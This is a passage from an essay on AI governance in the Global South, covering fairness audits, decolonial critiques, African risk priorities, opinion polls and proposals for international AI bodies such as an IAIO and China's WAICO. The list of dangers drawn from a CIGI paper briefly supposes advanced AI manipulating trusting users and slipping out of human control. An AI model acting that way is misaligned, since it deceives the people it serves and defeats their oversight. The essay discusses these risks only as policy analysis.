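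South Asian writers also disagree about whether to draw on foreign approaches to AI governance. Mohanty's *AI Governance in South Asia* (2026) covers India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan. According to Mohanty, their shared priorities and challenges include learning from advanced economies, taking a balanced approach to regulation and paying attention to particular uses of AI. An Indian commentary, Policy Circle's *EU’s AI Act shows the way; India must move to playbooks*, recommends the European method of matching duties to risk. Bar and Bench's *Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?* argues that India should copy neither Europe nor the United States.

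Countries may copy the EU's AI Act wholesale less often than the debate about copying implies. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that few countries have followed the Act, and quotes the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo's view that the Act combines too many kinds of rule in one statute. In IAPP's *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say* (2025), lawyers and privacy specialists also doubted that the European model would become established in the region, although many of the region's hundreds of AI bills sort systems by risk, as the Act does.

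### Is the shortage one of money or of concepts?

Defenders of the standard methods can point out that these methods have worked in both regions. Three academic audits in India adapted the approach of *Gender Shades*, a 2018 American study that compared the error rates of commercial face analysis systems across groups. They found that services that did well on Western test data did much worse on Indian faces and voices. In Latin America, Eticas used an ordinary fairness toolkit, Aequitas, to find the disparities in both the child-welfare model and Robot Laura.

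Legal rights seem to transfer too. The court case in Buenos Aires relied on Argentina's own constitution. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* cites legal experts who say the European model fits parts of the region's existing regulatory culture, particularly in data protection and cybersecurity. A right to have a person review an automated decision is as useful in Brazil as in the Netherlands, if applicants know a machine made the decision and have someone to ask for a review.

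On this view, money and staff are lacking. Galdon Clavell and Magaard reach nearly the same conclusion, calling the gap a funding problem at root because people acquire auditing skills when somebody pays for audits. Eticas worked with the German development agency GIZ to assess 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region on modest budgets, and found something to fix in every one. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion but sets aside less than 0.5 per cent of it, under $22 million, for oversight.

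These cases suggest that audits need more than money. A funder paid for the child-welfare audit, but the findings stayed secret for six years. Amnesty International, a well-funded organisation, tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana and could not get access. Both cases needed a legal duty to open the system or publish the results.

Auditors also need money to pay for local knowledge. An equal-opportunity test can compare any groups, but someone must decide to compare castes, find a lawful way to record caste, and look for people missing from the database. A foreign team with a free toolkit could easily skip all three steps. Most of the failures that Sambasivan and colleagues describe come from omissions like these, so they are evidence of careless use more than of flaws in the tests themselves.

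Quotas are the strongest evidence that the concepts of fairness themselves differ. India's constitution allows "reservations", which set aside places for Dalits, Adivasis and other groups to make up for centuries of subordination. Nearly all the interviewees raised them as a way of making algorithms fair. Equal opportunity requires only that equally qualified people have the same chance. If an auditor measured qualification by exam marks, a university that followed Indian law could fail the equal opportunity test for admitting Dalits with lower marks.

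Even this difference does not prevent research, because assigning students to courses under quotas is a known mathematical problem that economists had already studied. Sambasivan and colleagues found that FAccT researchers had paid the problem almost no attention.

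## Which AI risks African and decolonial scholars put first

The failures in India and Latin America came from systems already in use, such as lending apps and welfare databases. Much of the best-known research from Oxford, London and the Bay Area is about systems still in development and threats such as engineered pandemics. Critics see this contrast as evidence that the field studies Western fears. If they are right, scholars and the public in other regions are likely to put different risks first.

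Many of these critics argue that present inequalities in AI continue power relations that European colonial rule established. Png set out one of the fuller versions of this decolonial argument for AI governance in 2022.

### The risks Png finds neglected

Png contrasts two approaches to AI governance. Bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO promote "inclusive" governance, in which more countries help write shared principles. Scholars and campaigners from the Global South, or allied with it, start from trade, ownership and colonial history. According to Png, the usual Northern list of dangers, from biased algorithms to autonomous weapons and runaway AI, omits much of what worries the second group.

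She first argues that poorer countries are not on the margins of AI, since so much of the mining, data labelling and product testing takes place there. On this view, a risk assessment should start before the model is finished.

She lists infrastructure first. Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple deliver content through interconnection points, where networks exchange traffic. More than twice as many countries in the Global South as in the Global North lack these points. Internet providers there pay more for access, while the profitable data flow north. Companies from outside Africa own most of the continent's undersea cables, fibre networks and data centres. Many African countries therefore keep sensitive data about their populations on servers abroad, for example in Ireland. Their governments may struggle to enforce privacy laws on servers they don't control.

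Png then turns to harms in the AI supply chain. Platforms hire low-paid workers in the South to label images and text, and some employers have withheld their pay. Mining the nickel, cobalt and graphite that the hardware needs has already damaged the environment. Png acknowledges that Northern researchers had begun to measure the energy used to train models, but says they overlooked electronic waste, the water that server farms use, and violence against Indigenous people around mines.

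Png's third concern is testing on people with little legal protection. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used its election analytics in Kenya and Nigeria before it used them in Western democracies. Her other example is the New Orleans police, who used predictive software from the American company Palantir. The New Orleans case fits her broad use of "South", which includes exploited people in rich countries, but it is not evidence of a difference between continents.

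Png drew these themes from a review of existing work. She did not count how often Northern researchers write about each one or ask people in the South to rank them. Her paper shows that a well-developed body of scholarship puts ownership and labour first, but it is weaker evidence of how far everyone else neglects them. GovAI's research plans for 2026 concentrate on AI companies and United States policy, which suggests that she is right about at least one leading centre.

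### The paradox of participation

Png, like Chan and colleagues, doubts that inviting more Southern experts to the meetings is enough. She borrows the term "paradox of participation" from scholars of development aid to describe how an institution can include people while the harm to them continues and the distribution of power stays the same.

An international body could ask ten African experts to comment on its draft principles for facial recognition and truthfully report that Africans took part. If it had already fixed the agenda and budget, however, the experts could improve the wording on bias but would have no chance to raise the ownership of data centres. They might also be unpaid, since Png notes that global AI initiatives often expect civil society groups to advise for free.

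Critics can apply the idea too easily, because almost any meeting leaves the world unequal and so could count as an example. A fairer test would be whether the newcomers could add an item to the agenda, redirect money or block a decision. Png's own evidence suggests that some participation passes this test. She cites programmes in Brazil, Mexico, India and the United States, some of which made officials more accountable by giving citizens' groups direct access to state institutions.

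She proposes three roles for Southern governments, researchers and campaigners. One is to challenge rules that exclude them, as two Kenyan groups did when they took their government to court over a national identity system. Another is to serve as recognised experts on what counts as harm. For instance, South Africa's Smart ID card reminds some citizens of the population register that the apartheid state used to segregate them, which a foreign privacy specialist could easily miss.

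The third role is to offer other ways of governing. Png mentions coalitions of states, such as the Group of 77; a "Non-Aligned Technology Movement" that the scholar Ulises Mejias proposed in 2020; and local communities that own the data they collect.

Png recognises a difficulty with all three roles, which the Kenyan lawsuit illustrates. The government and the groups suing it were both "Southern actors", but they wanted opposite things, and a seat for Kenya at an international body would have gone to the government.

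### How principles fail on the way

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) explain how a sensible principle can fail in a place its designers did not have in mind. They describe three kinds of problem: countries that consume AI have less power than those that produce it, governance treats AI as a technical matter separate from society, and principles assume access that many people lack.

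In their clearest case, herders in Kenya used an American image-recognition tool to detect malnutrition in their cattle. Its developers had trained it on Western breeds such as Holstein and Angus, which are heavier than local Boran and Sahiwal cattle, so it kept classifying healthy animals as underfed. Engineers who could inspect the model might have called it explainable, but the herders didn't know what data the developers had used, and they came to distrust the tool.

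Openness can fail in a similar way. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, wanted to use biblical texts that anyone could read online in more than 300 languages. The Jehovah's Witnesses in the United States owned the copyright, and the researchers faced restrictions when they asked for formal access.

Errors also do more damage where people cannot contest them. An Indian system for detecting welfare fraud removed 1.9 million claimants. A later check of 200,000 cases found that 15,000 people, or 7.5%, had been wrongly removed. If the same rate held for the rest, the total would be over 140,000. Officials had trusted the algorithm over the documents claimants brought them. Complaining to a multinational company is often no easier, because its regional office handles sales while its AI policy staff are at headquarters, usually in the United States.

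Anthony and colleagues say that the main AI risks in the Global South today have more to do with long-standing extraction and exclusion than with Northern ideas of AI safety. Their evidence is cases and conversations with other experts, which show that these harms are real but not how they rank against other risks. They also point out that marginalised communities in Europe and North America suffer many of the same harms. Another risk they name is that poorer countries may miss out on AI's benefits, such as diagnostic help where doctors are scarce.

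### The argument from international law

In *TWAILing AI Governance* (2025), Mudeyi, a trainee advocate in Kenya, and Effoduh, a law professor in Toronto, ask what stops governments from changing this. They draw on Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school of legal scholars who argue that international law appears neutral but sustains colonial-era hierarchies.

Mudeyi and Effoduh point chiefly to bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. If an African government passes a law that makes a foreign company's data business there less profitable, the company may be able to claim that the law breaches the treaty. A government that fears such a claim may never pass such a law. Mudeyi and Effoduh argue that World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property add to the problem by protecting the technology that Northern companies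 already own.

This explanation is more specific than "coloniality", and researchers could test it against treaty texts and arbitration records. Mudeyi and Effoduh name no investor who has defeated an African data law in this way. Their claim that the treaties prevent countries from passing such laws is too strong, since they mention that Nigeria requires companies to store certain data inside the country, and Okolo and Raji count about 38 African states with data protection laws. The treaties could still discourage governments from passing stricter rules or enforcing the ones they have.

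They call for more cooperation among Southern states and for lawyers to stop treating technology as neutral. They also want international law to recognise data sovereignty, meaning a state's right to control data from its territory, much as newly independent states claimed their oil and minerals. But unlike oil, much of this data is about citizens, and a government that keeps it at home can search it more easily. Mudeyi and Effoduh warn that AI surveillance in Africa and Asia serves domestic elites as well as foreign powers.

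These scholars also describe privacy and transparency as Northern anxieties that crowd out more urgent matters. Northern researchers may define privacy too narrowly, as Png argues, but privacy is also an African concern. The Kenyan groups that challenged the identity system relied on the right to privacy in Kenya's constitution.

In a later paper, *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) turn this critique into four tests of a fair AI economy: who receives the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a say in technical standards, and whether poorer countries gain the capacity to build and govern AI. They argue that the main UN treaty on economic and social rights legally obliges richer states to cooperate on this. The world is far from passing these tests. By their figures, the United States has more than 2,500 data centres, while all of Africa has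 around 150.

### What African governments put in writing

Okolo and Raji turn from scholars to governments, whose published priorities are easier to check. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, which drew on dozens of African experts, sorts risks into four groups. Environmental risks include electronic waste and the water that data centres consume. System-level risks cover bias and data protection. Structural risks include unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI. Risks to African values include misinformation and the loss of local knowledge.

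The African Union sorts AI risks into four groups according to which part of society could suffer, while the European Union's AI Act sorts systems by level of risk. The African Union's groups match much of Png's list. None of them, as Okolo and Raji describe them, is about humans losing control of advanced AI.

National politicians follow the decolonial scholars less closely. Rwanda's AI strategy takes a decolonial approach, but the Nigerian bill that Okolo and Raji examine in most detail emphasises safety, privacy and non-discrimination, and has no provisions on sustainability or inclusive growth. A 2023 Kenyan bill would license AI and robotics, and includes "human safety and security" among its principles. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration that came with a proposed $60 billion fund for AI, so their leaders evidently regard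 having too little AI as a serious danger.

Dependence on foreign technology remains prominent in more recent work. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) lists it among the risks that Africa is particularly vulnerable to.

China's place in decolonial critiques is ambiguous. Png notes that observers describe its technology projects abroad both as a new colonialism and as an alternative to Western domination. Mudeyi and Effoduh list Beijing with Brussels and Washington as places where others write Africa's rules. Okolo and Raji report that China holds almost 70% of the world's AI patents, against 14% for the United States. Such critiques therefore do not represent Chinese scholars' views. Concordia's survey found that some of these scholars work on the safety of the most capable models, so interest in those models' risks isn't confined to the West.

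### The African case for worrying about advanced AI

Some African scholars argue that their countries have more reason than most to worry about future AI systems. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues consider systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable work. They expected such systems in five to ten years. They take an ability that future AI may have and ask how it would affect a weakness many Southern countries already have.

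They find six dangers:

- **Poverty.** Many countries have grown by exporting goods and services made with cheap labour. If machines can do the work, companies in rich countries may bring it home, starting with telemarketing and computer services.
- **War.** Autonomous weapons would let small groups carry out large attacks in regions that already have the most armed conflicts.
- **Dictatorship.** AI could watch dissidents continuously, and automated forces would be less likely than soldiers to refuse an order.
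- **Manipulation.** Systems that know their users well could deceive people who trust technology and have had little schooling.
- **Cultural subordination.** Western worldviews could become harder to escape as people rely on AI for more things.
- **Loss of control.** Developers have no sure way to make advanced models act on good values, and the consequences could include human extinction.

Abungu and colleagues reject the objection that armed groups in poor countries could never obtain advanced weapons. They argue that foreign powers often arm such groups, as several have reportedly done in Sudan, that groups can also turn to smugglers or commercial drones, and that weapons get cheaper over time. This answer is reasonable for weapons that are cheap to copy but weaker for systems that need a large data centre.

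Their argument is strongest where it depends on local conditions. A country with corrupt courts and a weak data regulator has less protection from automated surveillance. But they generalise across more than 130 countries, and at one point call it "infinitely likely" that new rulers will feel freer to copy repressive predecessors. The wave of democratisation they describe on the same page shows this is wrong.

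Extinction would be no worse for Kenya than for Canada, so it gives Kenyans and Canadians the same reason to care about advanced AI. Abungu and colleagues need the other five dangers to show that the South has more at stake.

Institutional ties can't separate the two groups, since both include scholars who have worked or studied at institutions in the Global North. Critics could reply that African scholars are promoting Oxford's agenda here. Abungu is a doctoral student at Cambridge and an affiliate of its existential risk centre, one co-author works at GovAI, and the paper repeatedly cites Dafoe, GovAI's founder, on what future AI could do. But Png was at Oxford when she wrote her critique, and Effoduh teaches in Canada.

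Abungu also coordinates the ILINA Program in Nairobi, where another of the paper's co-authors is a researcher. In September 2024 ILINA asked in a commentary whether the African Union's strategy contained concrete safety proposals or "high-tech hype". In May 2025 Abungu, Joanna Wiaterek and Okolo published a Brookings Institution article on building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa.

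### How far the two agendas overlap

Okolo's name on that article shows that the division isn't strict. She is one of the scholars who say that the West dominates AI governance, but *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (Okolo, 2024) describes her contribution to an international scientific report on the most capable systems. Abungu and colleagues draw on decolonial studies for their argument about culture, and Mudeyi and Effoduh link to Abungu's work for CIGI and to ILINA's commentary.

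Others have tried to put both sets of concerns into a single agenda. The University of Cape Town's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* groups risks under malicious use, malfunction and systemic effects, the same headings as the *International AI Safety Report*. The risks it lists are more local, including election disinformation, online violence against women, unreliable models trained on Western data, and job losses in outsourced office work. The agenda's definition of AI safety also covers existential risks from highly advanced systems.

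African governments have done little about either set of risks. According to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), the agenda paper found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the states measured. No African country had a dedicated AI safety institute at the time. The Global Center on AI Governance, which helped develop the agenda, now lists an African hub on AI safety, peace and security among its projects.

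The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing and remedies. People who expect human-level AI within a few years have reason to spend scarce effort on it now, while those who expect it much later, or never, will prefer to help data workers who are suffering today. Abungu and colleagues want people who care about the South to influence how companies develop advanced models. Png, like Mudeyi and Effoduh, wants to change who owns the infrastructure and writes the law.

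Better pay for data workers in Nairobi would not make an advanced model easier to control, and a perfectly controllable model could still run on foreign servers and put Kenyans out of work. Access to computing power would help with both kinds of problem. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* cites an estimate that 95% of African AI practitioners rely on ordinary laptops or free online tools with awkward limits. Researchers with so little computing power can't build much of their own or independently test the systems they import.

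### What opinion surveys can and can't show

Both groups of scholars cite opinion polls and draw opposite conclusions from them, but neither group has asked a representative sample of the public which risks matter most.

Abungu and colleagues cite three polls that found more confidence in poorer countries. Ipsos reported in 2022 that people in developing countries were more optimistic about AI's effect on their lives. Gillespie and colleagues found in 2023 that people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in the Global North did. Edelman reported in 2024 that trust in technology was higher in developing countries and had declined in Britain and the United States. Abungu and colleagues regard this trust as a weakness, because trusting people may be easier to manipulate. (They exclude China from the Global South, so one of the four countries in the 2023 result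 doesn't belong to the group they are describing.)

Anthony and colleagues cite the Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2021 World Risk Poll, in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. They link this distrust to those countries' exclusion from decisions about AI.

Both results can be true. Brazil, China, India and South Africa are middle-income countries, and people in much poorer places may feel differently. Polling methods probably matter too. Ipsos runs its international AI polls online, while the World Risk Poll uses telephone and face-to-face interviews. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, according to Okolo and Raji, so an online poll there would mainly reach people who already benefit from digital technology. All four polls are at least two years old, and opinion may have changed as more people have used AI.

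Even a perfect poll about optimism would not show which risks people put first, because it would measure the balance between all the benefits and all the harms they expect, not how the harms compare with one another. The invented scores below show that net optimism, the expected benefit minus the three harms, can vary independently of how people rank those harms.

| Invented scores | Country A | Country B | Country C |
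|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| Harm from job losses | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Harm from surveillance | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harm from loss of control | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Net optimism | +6 | −3 | +6 |

Countries A and B rank the three harms in the same order, but A is optimistic about AI and B is pessimistic. Country C is as optimistic as A but ranks the harms in the opposite order. A pollster who asked only whether AI would do more good than harm would group A with C and miss that A and B rank the harms the same way.

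Real answers are even harder to interpret. Gillespie and colleagues found that people who feared particular risks could remain just as excited about AI. Someone in rural India may welcome a diagnostic app because the alternative is no doctor, and still worry about who keeps the records. A person whose greatest fear is that her country will be left behind would probably also count as an optimist. Trust also may not last. The Kenyan herders were willing to try the cattle tool until it kept getting the diagnosis wrong.

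A better poll would ask people in each country to rank the same list of risks, including loss of control, foreign ownership of data and the treatment of data workers. It would also interview people who are not online. It would need to explain the risks in plain terms, since the 2023 study found that Brazilians trusted AI far more than they understood it. Until someone runs such a poll, "African priorities" will mean the priorities of African scholars and officials, who disagree among themselves.

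## Proposals for global AI institutions and the states they leave out

Researchers in Oxford, London and the United States have also designed global institutions for AI. Their designs are a good test of whether a geographically narrow field produces worse proposals, because the researchers have to state who the members are, who makes decisions and what happens to countries that stay out.

Two of the best-known proposals appeared in the summer of 2023, a few months before the first AI safety summit. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, outlined four possible bodies. Three of its 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, the founder of GovAI. One worked at OpenAI, and another was both at the University of Toronto and an OpenAI contractor. The others were at Oxford, Montreal, Columbia, Harvard and Stanford.

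*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposed a single body and described it in detail. Its 12 authors included two Microsoft employees and researchers from GovAI, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, Columbia and Cornell. Three people worked on both papers, and none of the 20 authors across the two listed an affiliation with an institution in the Global South or China.

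### Four bodies on older models

Ho and colleagues based each body on organisations that already exist.

| Proposed body | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence on opportunities and risks | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change; similar panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | International bodies for civil aviation, nuclear inspection and money laundering |
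| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries; the Global Fund; the nuclear fuel bank |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | CERN in particle physics; ITER in nuclear fusion |

They do not specify a voting rule for any of the four. For the commission, they would like broad geographic representation in the main decision-making bodies and mostly scientists in the working groups. But they warn that such representation may make scientific agreement harder, because there is so little research on the risks of advanced AI. By comparison, the climate panel's latest assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers.

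Ho and colleagues think the governance organisation may need broad membership to reach long-term consensus, but that a small group of frontier or like-minded states may have to deal with urgent risks first. They expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead the safety project, with other countries joining over time, because perceptions of AI risk vary around the world. By that reasoning, governments qualify to lead if they already agree about the risk, which favours those whose advisers share the concerns common in Oxford and San Francisco.

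Methods for getting states to follow the rules range from mild to harsh. Many states follow the international rules on money laundering without being full members of the body that writes them, because they think it is in their interest. Others may need money and technical help to comply. As harsher measures, members could make access to AI or computing power conditional on taking part, or refuse to import AI from countries without a certificate.

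### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), whose central task would be to certify that a state regulates its AI companies to an agreed minimum standard. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already used the name for a proposed intergovernmental body that would begin as a forum for debate and gradually become a regulator.

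The model is civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground airlines itself, but if the American regulator decides that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. Similarly, ports can detain ships from states that fail their shipping audits.

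Trager and colleagues suggest that each state should require licences for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation (for example, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations), for the firms that train them, and for data centres above a certain size (for example, 1,000 advanced chips). The IAIO would check the law and the government's ability to enforce it. Certified states would refuse to import AI products from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

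In a stronger version, a state could get a certificate only by writing these trade bans into its own law. Governments often fail to punish rule-breakers because each would rather leave it to the others. Here the punishment would happen by default unless governments acted together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that, under this version, the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

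As evidence that such regimes work, they report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. They also report that 76% of countries complied with anti-money-laundering rules in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Better aircraft must explain much of the first change, and the second figure measures compliance, not how much money criminals launder.

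The scheme leaves out military AI, on the grounds that private companies do most of the leading work and that arms control is slow. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that similar exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample, and that the rules for those areas are often unpublished. Other states could therefore learn about a country's companies from a certificate, but would learn little about its army.

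### Kenya applies for a certificate

Kenya has no company at the frontier of AI, so its case shows what the scheme would mean for most of the world's states.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary for GovAI, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few willing major governments could start the IAIO and agree on its standards, and that their trade policies would give others a reason to join. The longer report recommends including non-frontier states in the core group that manages the process, with input from every UN member, but also considering a smaller start in parallel. A non-frontier state such as Kenya might therefore help write the standards or receive them after other governments have written them.

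Kenya's parliament would then pass a licensing law. Probably no Kenyan company would need a licence to train a frontier model, but the auditors would still want to see the law and a regulator able to enforce it. Parliament could start from Kenya's 2023 bill on licensing AI and robotics.

Kenya could save the cost of a specialised agency by asking the IAIO to monitor firms on its behalf, while keeping the power to penalise them. It could also expect help with its regulations. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses.

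With a certificate, Kenyan firms could sell AI products in all the member states. Kenya would also become eligible to buy advanced chips, though exporting countries could still refuse for other reasons.

The wording of the import ban determines what Kenya would lose without a certificate. In one passage, Trager and colleagues would admit only products whose supply chains are entirely within certified jurisdictions. In their list of the scheme's elements, they require only that the AI was trained in a certified jurisdiction. If Kenya had no certificate, a Nairobi firm that built an app on an American model could sell it in London under the second rule but not under the first. Read literally, the first rule could even shut an American model out of the market because workers in Nairobi had labelled its training data. AI companies would then have a good reason to move that work elsewhere, and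 Kenyan data workers would lose their jobs even though the law is about frontier models.

The stronger version of the bans would also require Kenya to stop importing AI products from uncertified states. This would do Kenya little harm if every large economy joined, but a great deal if China stayed out. The figures below are invented.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | All large markets join | China stays out |
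|---|---|---|
| Trade Kenya loses if it has no certificate | 500 | 300 |
| Cost of the law and audits if it joins | 20 | 20 |
| Trade with uncertified states it gives up if it joins | 0 | 200 |
| Advantage of joining over staying out | 480 | 80 |
| Kenya's position as a member, compared with no scheme at all | −20 | −220 |

Kenya should join in both cases, since membership costs less than exclusion, but it could still be worse off than if the scheme didn't exist. The last row leaves out the value of safer AI, technical help and any shared technology. Kenya benefits overall if these are worth more than $20 million a year to it, or $220 million in the second case. They may well be worth that much, because a pathogen designed with AI could reach Nairobi from anywhere. Trager and colleagues say the structure benefits all states, but the trade incentive would lead Kenya to join whether or not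 that was true.

Trager and colleagues leave Kenya's voting power undecided. They mention votes weighted by the size of each economy, permanent board seats for some states, and decisions by consensus. Kenya produces roughly a thousandth of the world's output, so weighted votes would give it almost no influence. Consensus would give it a formal veto, though they note that consensus tends to favour powerful states in practice. They also find appealing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s practice of reserving board seats for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. They want seats for states without frontier AI as well, but Kenya would have to compete for these with most of the world.

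States might not be the right holders of votes. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, and its members include indigenous groups. Trager and colleagues praise this arrangement. Under a similar one, Kenyan campaign groups could have their own votes, so the government would not be Kenya's only representative.

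Inspection would also be unequal. States with leading laboratories would inspect their own companies, because an international inspector might leak technical secrets. That risk is real, and Trager and colleagues cite suspicions that states used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. But the companies able to cause the most harm would then have the fewest foreign inspectors. Poorer states would be more likely to have the IAIO inspect their companies. Trager and colleagues mention making such monitoring a condition of trade for some countries, though they expect controversy and warn that it could weaken the regime.

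### Small clubs and wide membership

Trager and colleagues think a small club and a global regime could coexist, with some standards applying everywhere and allies enforcing stricter ones among themselves. Allied governments share sensitive information more readily, and more easily trust one another's judgement when they can't share it. A small club also spends less time negotiating.

In her essay for GovAI, Adan cites the global minimum tax on companies as an example of rules that began in a small group and spread. The OECD and the G20, a forum of large economies, discussed the tax first, and more than 130 countries eventually joined the plan. The example is better evidence for starting small than for leaving out the Global South, because the G20 already included China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. The early AI forums were narrower. When Adan wrote in 2023, only four of the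 OECD's 38 members and five of the 29 in the Global Partnership on AI were usually counted as part of the Global South.

Her case for wide membership starts from the risk that a single country could endanger everyone by allowing the publication of an AI tool that helps people design biological weapons. Such tools need relatively little computing power, so developers in many countries may already be able to build them. The tools that make Kenya's cooperation most urgent could therefore fall well below Trager's example of a computation threshold for licensing, and the IAIO would need a separate rule for them.

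Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost about $3 million in 2026. A club of today's frontier states would then cover a shrinking share of the places where people could train a dangerous model.

But this argument shows only that a regime needs every state to follow its rules. The regime could in principle secure compliance through trade bans, without giving every state a vote. Adan responds that countries that take part in early talks are more likely to stay committed, and that those that join later may find terms they cannot accept. For example, a poor country may see rules focused on stopping the spread of dangerous technology as limits on its development.

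Commitment matters because governments can pass a law to satisfy auditors and then do little to enforce it. The Global Index on Responsible AI often found no sign that governments in the Global South were implementing their existing frameworks. If no company in a country builds frontier models, a government pressured to pass a law on them would have little reason to spend money enforcing it.

Adan's historical examples are weaker. She attributes the failure of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement to mistrust among the countries left out, but opposition within rich countries contributed at least as much. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting treaty in 2012.

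She also argues that Southern countries have expertise that the frontier states lack, for instance from collecting and labelling data, and that it is wrong to exclude most governments from decisions about AI products, since these products affect people everywhere. The second argument would hold even if a small club worked perfectly, so evidence about speed can't refute it.

### Sharing the benefits

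Both teams propose offering poorer states something in return for following rules. Ho's Frontier AI Collaborative is the fullest offer. AI companies may neglect poor customers' languages and needs, charge prices they can't afford, or restrict access to models so tightly that nobody can adapt them for local use. Gavi deals with a similar problem in medicine by pooling money and promising in advance to buy vaccines, which gives manufacturers a reason to produce for poor countries. An AI version might pay a company to build a health assistant in Amharic and negotiate a lower price for it. The Collaborative would also pay for education and infrastructure, and work with local firms and charities.

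Ho and colleagues support their point about unsuitable products with a paper on decolonial AI that Png co-wrote. Png would probably still object that buying access from an American company leaves the company in control. In the most ambitious version of the Collaborative, however, a broad coalition of states would control advanced AI itself, which comes much closer to the change in ownership she wants. Ho and colleagues worry that this would spread dangerous technology, and say the Collaborative might need to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes.

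They acknowledge that the obstacles that keep poor people from benefiting from AI go much deeper than lack of access, and that money spent on the Collaborative might do more good in other development programmes.

Trager and colleagues say that the IAIO or a separate body should share safe AI technology, but they leave this out of their list of the regime's elements. The list covers trade controls in detail, so a government reading it would learn far more about the penalties than about the benefits.

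Later work also proposes benefit sharing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would set safety standards, inspect frontier AI development, and promote research, access and benefit sharing. The benefits could include training, computing infrastructure and joint priorities for projects that serve the public good. Joint priorities would add to the earlier offers if poorer members helped to set them, since those members could then help choose which problems to work on. The proposal also includes an AI partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, so the agency would exist alongside a much more exclusive project.

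Supporters of benefit sharing disagree about whether it is a reward or a right. Ho and colleagues suggest offering membership of the Collaborative to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot argue that richer states already have a legal duty to cooperate. On their view, a hospital in Malawi should not lose its diagnostic software because the government failed an audit. But unconditional benefit sharing gives states no extra reason to follow the safety rules, and rich countries may be less willing to pay for it.

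### Organisations designed in China

In July 2025, China proposed a global AI body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

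WAICO's founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Its membership is far more Southern than that of the early Western forums, but its 29 founders are only about 15% of UN members. The Global Partnership on AI also had 29 members when Adan wrote.

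In a speech reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping presented the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) as a response to the call of the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO is outside the UN system. The summary *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes it as open to all sovereign states.

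Adan warned in 2023 that if Western countries left the South out, China could fill the gap. WAICO fits her warning, but it doesn't show that exclusion was the cause. Brazil already belonged to the Global Partnership on AI when she wrote, and it still signed in Shanghai. Governments may want a place in every forum that might matter.

Another Chinese-led design, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published that November, calls for a system centred on the United Nations. The report's two leaders were Yi Zeng, of the AGILE Index, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had also worked on Trager's report. Everyone in the writing group worked at a Chinese institution or for the conference.

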